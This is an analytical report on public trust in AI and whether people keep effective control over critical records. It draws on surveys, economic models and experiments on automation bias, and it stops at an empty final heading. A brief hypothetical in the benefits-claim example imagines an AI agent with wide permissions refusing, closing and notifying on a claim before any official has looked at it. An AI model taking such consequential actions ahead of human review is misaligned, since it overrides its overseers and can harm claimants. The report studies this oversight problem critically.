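# Trust in AI and whether people can keep control of critical data

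## What does it mean for people to control critical data?

Critical data are records whose loss, alteration or misreading can harm people's finances, health, liberty or security. For most of the history of record-keeping, clerks, doctors and officials read, updated, interpreted and acted on these records themselves. Computers first took over storage and arithmetic, then some narrow judgements, using fixed rules and later AI systems that learn patterns from past cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the uses of automated decision-making. AI agents go further because they can take actions, such as changing files or databases, as well as give answers. The question is whether relying on these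 systems moves control from people to machines, even where a person still signs the decision.

Benefits records, medical records and companies' live databases are all critical data, but errors in them harm people differently. A benefits record holds someone's income, medical evidence and entitlement, and a mistake in it can stop the money they need for rent. A medical record holds test results, scans and clinicians' reports on them, and the next doctor will rely partly on it to treat the patient. A company's live database, which engineers call the production database, holds the current state of the business, including customers' balances and orders. A claimant whose payment stops will notice within weeks, while a patient may never learn that a report left out a shadow on a scan. One bad command in a live database can damage thousands of accounts in seconds, though the company may be able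 to restore them all if it kept a good copy.

### Five forms of control

Control over data is the ability to decide who may read, write, interpret, act on and restore a record. An institution can keep control of some of these actions and give up control of others.

- **Access** covers who may open the record, and also which parts of it reach the person who decides.
- **Writing** means adding to the record, changing it or deleting from it.
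- **Interpreting** turns the record into something a person can use, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a summary. It can leave every entry untouched and still settle the case.
- **Acting** is the step with consequences outside the record: paying, refusing, treating, freezing an account.
- **Restoring** means putting the record and its consequences right after an error. It takes an earlier copy, a log of what changed, and someone with the power to order the reversal.

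Computer security has traditionally concentrated on access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that this is not enough once software acts. It divides what a system may do into data access, inference rights, tool rights (which other programs it may call) and action rights, and points out that ordinary access control governs only data access. The scheme has no separate category for writing or restoring data. Both deserve one, because a false entry can mislead readers long after the decision that produced it, and because an error is much less serious if it can be reversed quickly.

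People can keep some forms of control over a live database while giving up others. A company might let an AI agent read its customer accounts but not change them. If staff freeze whichever accounts the agent labels fraudulent, the agent has a great deal of control over how the data is interpreted, even though it has no control over writing. If the agent could instead change accounts freely, but two engineers held the backups where it could not reach them, people would have given up control over writing but kept the ability to restore the data.

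### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right, on paper, to make or overturn a decision, while effective authority is the power to change the outcome in practice. To have effective authority, a person needs information, time, skill and enough standing to disagree without suffering for it.

Economists drew this line long before anyone applied it to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who can always overrule a subordinate. The subordinate looks into the possible projects and learns their value with probability *e*; the superior does her own research and learns it with probability *E*. When she knows the answer, she picks the project she likes best. When she does not, she approves what the subordinate proposes, since choosing blind might be worse. Her expected gain is

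*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*, less the cost of her research,

where *B* is the value to her of her best project and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the subordinate's preferences fit hers. The subordinate's choice therefore stands in a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of cases. If the superior informs herself one time in ten and the subordinate nine times in ten, that share is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and she has kept every bit of her formal authority.

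Rubber-stamping is her best choice given what she knows, and overload or urgency makes it more common by leaving her less time to find out more. Aghion and Tirole were writing about firms, where the subordinate has a career and interests of his own. A scoring program has no career, though the firm that sold it and the manager who set its targets do have interests. The gap in information is still similar enough for the model to apply, since an officer with four minutes for each file has a low *E*.

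According to EDPS, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had the right to override the category, but most could make little use of it because they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer must have causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the case), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Much of this comes from the workplace. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists, among other items, a job description that mentions the power to override, a limit on each shift's workload, and the right to halt the whole system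 without reprisal.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person can rely on a system they do not trust, or trust one that is not trustworthy. The standard account, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on a system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Lee and See equate it with what the automation can actually do.

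People's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, and an officer may follow a score she doubts because she has forty more files to clear by evening. Reliance is therefore poor evidence of trust, and neither is evidence that the system works.

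Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads people to leave useful automation unused. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

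Trust needs to be more than well calibrated on average. Lee and See also ask for *resolution*, meaning that a large change in capability produces a matching change in trust, and *specificity*, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A benefits system might read payslips almost perfectly but handwritten doctors' letters badly, so an officer who trusts it equally on both will trust it too little on payslips or too much on letters. The system might also get worse after a software update, and trust that was right before the update would then be too high.

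None of this gives anybody control. An officer may know exactly which letters the system misreads and have no means of correcting them.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is checking a system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias is following a system's output over contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Bias produces errors of commission, where a person does something wrong because the system recommended it, and errors of omission, where a person fails to do something necessary because no alert appeared. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates omission with a pilot using autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no warning sounds, although the altimeter shows the discrepancy.

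The altimeter matters to the definition because, without contrary evidence within reach, the pilot would have made a mistake but shown no bias. Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the system anyway. They also hold that errors forced by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. This affects who is to blame when an officer has no time to open the file, since she is not biased and it is her employer who has taken away her effective authority.

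Researchers disagree about whether complacency and bias are distinct. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined them in one model after years of mostly separate study, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably. The weak form of bias closely resembles complacency, but keeping both terms is useful because the problems may need different remedies. An officer who has stopped opening files is not paying attention, while one who reads the contrary evidence and still defers to the score lacks the confidence or standing to overrule it, which a longer time limit will probably not fix. Experiments on human checkers often measure only the end result, the catch rate, which is the share of a system's errors that the checker notices and corrects.

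### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Descriptions of it usually place the person in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts.

A human *in* the loop is a necessary step in a process, which produces nothing until that person contributes. A human *on* the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can change or stop its output. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), call the in-the-loop role constitutive and the on-the-loop role corrective. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes their distinction as one of kind, not degree. A human *over* the loop decides whether to use the system, on which cases, and when to switch it off. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses a nearly equivalent term, "human-in-command",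 for people who keep ultimate authority over a system.

Radiology can show people in, on and over the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which a radiologist spots a wrong AI output, overrides it and changes the tool's report, while a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The committee is over the loop. The radiologist is on the loop if reports go out automatically unless someone intervenes, and in the loop if the hospital releases no report without a signature.

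Baum and Laux reject ranking these roles by closeness, with "in" as the safest. They argue that oversight is an on-the-loop role, because it means being prepared and able to intervene, and a person who must approve every case may do nothing more than approve. (What the law requires of that person is a separate question.) The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers now use it to suggest safety without examining what the oversight involves. The complaint seems fair, because the phrase describes a person's position but not whether that person can change anything.

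### One disability claim, from application to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Denise Harker, a warehouse worker with a back injury, applies for disability benefit. The agency uses an AI system to prepare claims, and a case officer signs each decision.

**Access.** Harker's file has thirty documents in three databases. The officer controls access if she decides which documents the system may open and can easily read any of them herself. The system controls access if it picks out eight documents for her and she has no practical way to see the other twenty-two.

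A hospital letter says that Harker can walk 200 metres "on a good day", but the system's summary omits that qualification. If people control **writing** to the record, the summary stays a draft until the officer has compared it with the letter. Otherwise it goes straight into the record, and everyone who later handles the claim works from it.

**Interpreting.** The system gives Harker 42 points out of 100 for the severity of her limitations, and the agency pays claimants who score at least 50. An officer in control knows what went into the score, weighs it against the rest of the file and can reach a different figure. An officer who sees only "42: not eligible" lacks the information to do this. Someone must also be responsible for the threshold. If officials chose 50, they exercised control from over the loop, but if the software adjusts the threshold by itself from past cases, no official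 chose it.

Both errors of automation bias can occur here. The officer makes an error of commission if she accepts the 42 despite having a physiotherapist's report in front of her that states Harker cannot stand for ten minutes. She makes an error of omission if the hospital letter mentions a second specialist, the system doesn't flag the missing report, and she never asks for it.

**Acting.** An officer in the loop must sign each refusal before it goes out, while an officer on the loop has, say, two days to recall a refusal the system sent overnight. Requiring a signature can be the weaker form of control if the officer signs two hundred refusals a day and an officer on the loop would have time to read the doubtful ones. An AI agent with wider permissions could send the refusal, close the claim and notify the housing office before anyone at the agency had looked at the case.

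**Restoring.** When Harker appeals, people control restoration if the appeal panel can compare the summary with the original letter, correct the record, order back payment and make sure the housing office corrects its copy. They have lost control if the panel can only rerun the claim on the same faulty summary, which returns 42 again, or if a nightly update overwrites the correction.

Even if the agency lets only its officer sign, the system can still decide Harker's claim by selecting eight documents or omitting four words from a letter.

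### Accuracy and control

If the system had been right about Harker, her claim would have ended well, but the officer would have had no more control than when it was wrong. Control is different from accuracy, which is how often decisions match what the facts and the rules require. People have control if they can change a decision, and the way the system makes decisions, when they judge that they should.

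*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that grades AI agents by the user's role, from operator down to observer, treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Designers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a limited one run unattended on a simple task.

One agency's system might decide 98 in 100 claims correctly but let officers alter nothing, while another's decides 90 correctly and lets officers reopen any file. More claimants may well get the correct decision from the first agency, particularly if officers at the second tend to overturn good decisions along with bad ones. But if the first system starts to fail, or Parliament changes the rules, the first agency's officers cannot respond.

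An auditor can measure accuracy by comparing decisions with the right answers, but measuring control requires finding out whether the result would have changed if the officer reviewing the system's recommendation had disagreed. If it would have, she may be fully in control even if she agrees with the system every time. An auditor therefore can't tell from a 99% approval rate alone whether the software is excellent or the officers are powerless.

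## How much do people trust AI, and how much do they rely on it?

Americans use AI far more than they did a year or two ago but trust it no more. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked whether they had used AI tools for each of eight activities. Of these adults, 51% had used them to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Quinnipiac also asked how much of the time they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI", and 3% answered "almost all of the time", 18% "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The first two answers total 21%, compared with 22% when Quinnipiac University (2025) asked the same question a year earlier.

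At least 30% of adults must therefore have used AI for research without saying they could trust it most of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". It may not be a contradiction, because someone who asks a chatbot for a list of books and then looks up each title in a library catalogue has used AI for research and can sensibly trust it only some of the time. Their trust is well calibrated if the chatbot does invent some titles. Jaiswal's colleague Brian O'Neill described the very similar 2025 figures as "reassuring", because they suggested healthy scepticism. The poll can't show which of them is right, because the interviewers did not ask whether people checked the answers.

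Other polls show similar growth in use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of 5,119 US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter used them daily, and one adult in five used them for medical advice.

Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic than non-users about its effect on the country, but they are just as worried about their data. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of heavy users. For personal privacy and data security, 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expected a negative effect.

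### Trust by task

A single question about trust in AI hides large differences between tasks. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 3,488 US adults said whether they were open to AI doing each of eight jobs alone, with a final human review, or not at all.

| Task | AI alone | AI with final human review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
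| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |

Pew attributes the pattern to what is at stake. That explains much of it, but 66% would accept AI in some role in reading medical scans, where a mistake can kill someone, compared with 43% for insurance claims. Pew did not ask for respondents' reasons, but an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so they may have been judging the insurer as much as the software. If so, a more accurate system would not reassure them, because they worry about whose interests it serves.

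Quinnipiac came close to testing accuracy and control separately. It asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. O'Neill took this as a sign of distrust in AI. But people could also want both because a less accurate reader may still catch some of a more accurate one's mistakes, or because they want someone who can answer for the result.

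Survey answers about AI depend heavily on how the question describes the human's role. Pew found only 30% of adults comfortable with their own doctor using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults in which 56% were comfortable with AI making those decisions if the doctor could override them, but only 9% were comfortable without any review by a doctor. The 56% is higher than Pew's figure even though AI seems to have a larger role, most likely because the question promised an override, though the two samples also differed.

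Respondents were also about as comfortable with AI reviewing their scans if a doctor could override it (53%) as with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI (52%). They seem to have assumed that the override would work, but a doctor with no time to look at the scan has formal authority over the AI and little practical control.

The same problem affects demands for a right to a human. *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (The Independent, 2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 US adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits. Denise Harker, the benefits claimant in the earlier example, could exercise that right and still reach an official who has no power to change the refusal.

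### The makers of AI, its users and its regulators

People can think well of an AI tool and badly of the company that makes it. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a broadcaster's summary of several polls, cites a May 2026 CNN survey of 2,480 US adults in which 69% had little or no trust in AI developers to act in their users' interests. That November, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) put confidence in tech leaders at 33%, lower than for the other groups in the survey. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that only 5% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll thought organisations representing their interests were leading AI's development, while 47% said they were not.

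Pollsters have asked less about the institutions that use AI, although these institutions hold critical data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In it, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. For public bodies, the closest figures come from the first wave of the Annenberg survey, in February and March 2026, when 24% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how well government services work and 31% expected a negative one.

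Trust in government to regulate AI may depend more on people's views of government than on their views of AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans doubted that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. WHIO suggests that these shifts happened because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between.

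### Differences between countries

The United States was at the bottom of the range in the Ipsos survey of 30 countries, with 31% of Americans trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54%. Trust was 32% in Japan, 39% in Great Britain, 49% in Germany, 65% in India and 81% in Singapore. Small differences between countries deserve little weight, because two surveys of the same country can produce quite different results. When Pew asked Americans in spring 2025 about regulating AI "effectively", 44% trusted their government to do it, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey from about the same time.

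The broadest evidence on trust in AI at work is a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI also summarises. The researchers asked whether people relied on AI output to inform decisions and felt comfortable giving AI tools the information they needed. These questions measure something closer to an intention to rely on AI than to a belief that its answers are true, so the results are not comparable with Quinnipiac's 21%.

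Across all countries, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly, and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it, and trust was a little lower, at 40% to 48%. The American gap between use and trust is therefore not universal. Employees use AI more in countries where they trust it more, though either could be causing the other.

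However, the respondents answered online, and those in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than the general population. The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. But Stanford HAI notes that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with higher AI adoption in richer countries, so the study's results may apply more to office workers in Lagos than to Nigerians in general.

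### How far institutions already rely on AI

A patient's distrust has little effect on what a hospital does with her record. In a separate West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, which Thompson also describes, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 53% had used AI to review test results or imaging, 50% to write clinical notes, and 47% to summarise medical records or retrieve information from them. Many of these uses involve interpreting the patient's record or adding to it.

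These figures count doctors who had used AI for a task, so they don't measure how many patients' treatment depended on it. A doctor who tried an AI summary once counts the same as one who now reads only AI summaries. The most common use among primary care doctors, at 78%, was looking up information about medicines, which may not involve a patient record.

The US government has also relied on AI for decisions about money. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a case in which the government used ChatGPT to sort grants by whether they touched on diversity, equity and inclusion. The court found too little human involvement, oversight and validation, and held that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", its own "chosen instrument". The case shows that an agency can use a chatbot to interpret records when people's funding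 is at stake, regardless of how much the public trusts AI, but one case can't show how common the practice is.

The Melbourne and KPMG study suggests that many workplaces have adopted AI faster than they have learned to supervise it. Employees in most countries reported less organisational support for governing AI responsibly, including monitoring, accountability and data security, than for adopting it or learning to use it.

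### Why people rely on AI they say they distrust

Convenience probably accounts for much of the voluntary use, since people who find a tool useful but imperfect have good reason to keep using it for small things. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 56% of respondents across the 30 countries expected AI to cut the time it takes them to get things done. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally and 42% thought it was good for society. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, so many of those who think AI is good for them must also worry about depending on it.

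Whether people use AI at work seems to depend more on their job than on how much they trust it. Quinnipiac found that 50% of college-educated workers used AI on the job, compared with 22% of workers without a degree. But trust barely differed by education. Among all adults, 22% of those with a degree and 19% of those without one trusted AI's information at least most of the time. Adults born between 1997 and 2008 trusted AI slightly more than those born between 1965 and 1980 (26% to 21%), but only 21% of the younger group's workers used it on the job, compared with 39% of the older group's. Employers or workloads may be pushing people to use AI, or desk jobs may contain more tasks that AI can do. These figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

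When a patient's scan goes through an AI system, the hospital made that choice, not the patient. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 53% of US adults said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. Asked whether a provider had used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no, and 46% weren't sure. Since 89% of clinicians use AI for work, some of the 37% are probably mistaken.

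For critical data, this lack of choice is the most important explanation. A claimant who distrusts the agency's scoring system can't avoid it the way they could a chatbot, because they still need the benefit.

### What survey answers leave out

Surveys disagree on how many people use AI. In 2026, Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, Quinnipiac found that about 73% had ever used an AI tool, and Annenberg found that 79% had used or "interacted with" AI in the past month. Most of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. All three surveys also depend on people noticing AI, and Stanford HAI warns that respondents may overlook it in navigation, recommendations and rankings. Questions about use can also miss people who are affected by AI without using it, such as someone whose insurer scores claims with AI software.

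Individual answers are also less stable than the totals. Annenberg's researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 41.9% to 39.5%, but the correlation between each person's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The share who reported using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, though other polls that year showed use growing. People may have used it less in summer, or may not keep a careful count.

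People can be confident in their ability to judge AI output without being good at it. Quinnipiac found that 56% of Americans were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, while 28% had shared a video and later learned that AI had made it. The 28% excludes people who never found out. Similarly, asking a case officer whether she trusts the system doesn't show how many of its errors she catches. In some experiments, people defer to AI that they say they distrust.

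## Do people who check AI output catch its mistakes?

People who check an automated system's work miss many of its mistakes, and they tend to miss more when the system has been reliable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Engineers automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

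Bainbridge saw two difficulties with having a person monitor an automated system. First, studies of vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot watch a display for much longer than half an hour when little happens on it. Second, if the machine decides faster than the operator and uses more data, the operator cannot check a decision by working it out again, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

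### The early experiments

Aviation researchers have studied this problem as "complacency". *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the constant routine caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the variable one caught about four-fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people caught most of the missed malfunctions whether or not the reliability varied.

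The participants had three tasks, and the last result suggests that they shifted their attention away from the one that seemed to run without their help, rather than simply being lazy.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid in a simulated cockpit with people who had only the gauges. They found both kinds of error that define automation bias. The first is omission, or missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the gauges. The second is commission, or following the aid when it is wrong. Some people did what the aid told them even though the gauges, which they knew to be accurate, showed that it was wrong.

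Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributed complacency and bias to people having limited attention and giving less of it to a system that has worked well. It found both problems in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor warnings reliably removed them. A person who isn't paying full attention can also read a gauge that contradicts the system without taking in what it means.

### How checking declines

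Suppose a case officer handles 40 benefit claims a day with a system that is wrong on 5% of them. At first she opens every file and finds about two errors a day. The other 38 files take up most of her time and contain no errors, so she begins to skip files that look routine.

Once the officer opens only half the files, she finds about one of the day's two errors and signs off on the other. Nobody tells her about the one she missed, because the claimant may not notice it or may appeal months later to a different office, and she can't tell it from a correct decision. She now sees one error in 40 claims instead of two, so the system seems to make half as many errors. That gives her a reason to open only a quarter of the files, after which she will see an error every other day and think even more highly of the system.

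The system has not changed. She would judge it correctly if she divided the number of errors she found by the number of files she opened, but few people keep count.

Parasuraman and Riley's review *Humans and Automation* lists workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. All three apply to the officer. Her heavy workload makes it tempting to skip checks, and because the system is consistently reliable, she doesn't see a run of errors that would make her careful again.

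### What reviewers miss

Reviewers catch wrong digits far more often than conceptual errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, so they knew where every error was.

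Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity.

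If developers improve a system by removing the simple slips first, the remaining errors will mostly be the kind reviewers catch least. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors even if they checked as carefully as before.

Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. It made no clear difference, perhaps because it was so small or because people were already trying. Other participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, about the same as the 66% for participants without this requirement.

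Half the participants saw three correct answers first and half saw three wrong ones, yet both groups did equally well on the remaining seven. This result is the hardest to explain by complacency. But three answers gave participants very little experience with the AI. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 experiment, and a case officer may have seen years of good results.

Attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of these conditions. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a lower opinion of it caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall.

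### A wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

Not everyone who distrusts AI checks it more strictly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, who on average were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, and was told either that a colleague had graded it or that an algorithm had. The exercise had five parts, already marked right or wrong, so anyone could work out the fair grade. The student had four parts right and deserved 8 in the harsh version, and had one right and deserved 2 in the lenient version.

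A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points from the fair grade. In the harsh version, teachers ended up 1.4 points away on average when the grade came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points, making the remaining unfairness 22% larger. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.9 for a colleague and 1.8 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

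The AI label therefore made teachers somewhat worse at correcting errors, but much of their apparent deference to AI was deference to any grade already on the page. They left nearly half of the harsh error in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and most of the lenient error whether they thought a colleague or AI had made it.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation for the difference between harsh and lenient grades: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's competence only after the teachers had regraded the work, and even in the harsh version teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

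Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade, although the differences between groups are uncertain. If case officers behave like these teachers, a claimant whom the system scored too low, such as Denise Harker, would do slightly worse than if one of the officer's colleagues had made the same mistake.

### Pathologists and the 25% line

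The teachers never graded the work unaided, so we can't tell which of them would have reached the right answer alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts judged each image twice, at least two weeks apart, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. The estimates came from a working AI system and were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for many of the rest.

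Overall, the AI helped. The experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

AI help can improve experts' estimates on average and still do more harm than good where a mistake could affect treatment. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI help, the expert moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

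The widely reported automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 cases divided by all 560 judgements. That total includes judgements in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must be higher among those in which it could have. However, no group did both rounds without AI, and visual estimates of this kind vary a great deal, so some experts might have changed a right estimate to a wrong one on a second look anyway.

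The countdown made harmful switches worse but not more common. There were 19 in each condition, but experts who switched wrongly ended up 28 points from the truth under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried, while those with more years of experience relied on it less.

### Can a better AI produce worse decisions?

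If people check a good system less than a poor one, improving the system could make the final decisions worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) shows how this could happen even if the person checking is entirely rational.

In his model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* measures how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the scores are noise, and as *a* rises good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good equals

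*s*^(*a* − 1) / [*s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)].

The recruiter can go along with the AI or make an effort that lowers her payoff by *C* and learn the truth for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so she makes the effort only when the chance lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

When *C* = 0.1 and *a* = 2, the AI alone would judge 75% of candidates correctly. The recruiter is unsure often enough to study 80% of them herself, and together they get 1.0% wrong. With *a* = 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but the recruiter studies only 41% of candidates, and the joint errors rise to 1.6%. With *a* = 5, the AI alone would be right 97% of the time, and the joint errors fall to 0.7%. Improving the AI from *a* = 2 to *a* = 3 therefore makes the joint decisions worse, yet the recruiter has made no mistake by her own standards, because she values the effort she saves more than the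 accuracy she loses.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. He could check their choices against the candidates' results in an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone, practised on eight with feedback, and then did the 32 that counted. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application, followed the AI more often and were less accurate than those with the 75% system.

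Dell'Acqua's results look less clear in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) than in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which calls them "clear and striking". Collins calculated raw accuracy from Dell'Acqua's regressions and found that recruiters made the right choice in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. Only a measure that combined each choice with the recruiter's confidence in it showed a statistically significant difference, and only barely. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the two systems in different words, which may have had its own effect.

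His main objection is that the better system would have scored 85% on its own. Recruiters who scored 74% with it must have overruled it often, and usually wrongly. They may have been less attentive than the others, but they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't account for this because it assumes that people who make an effort always find the right answer, whereas recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

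Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, which follows if accuracy is all that matters.

### People who rely on AI too little

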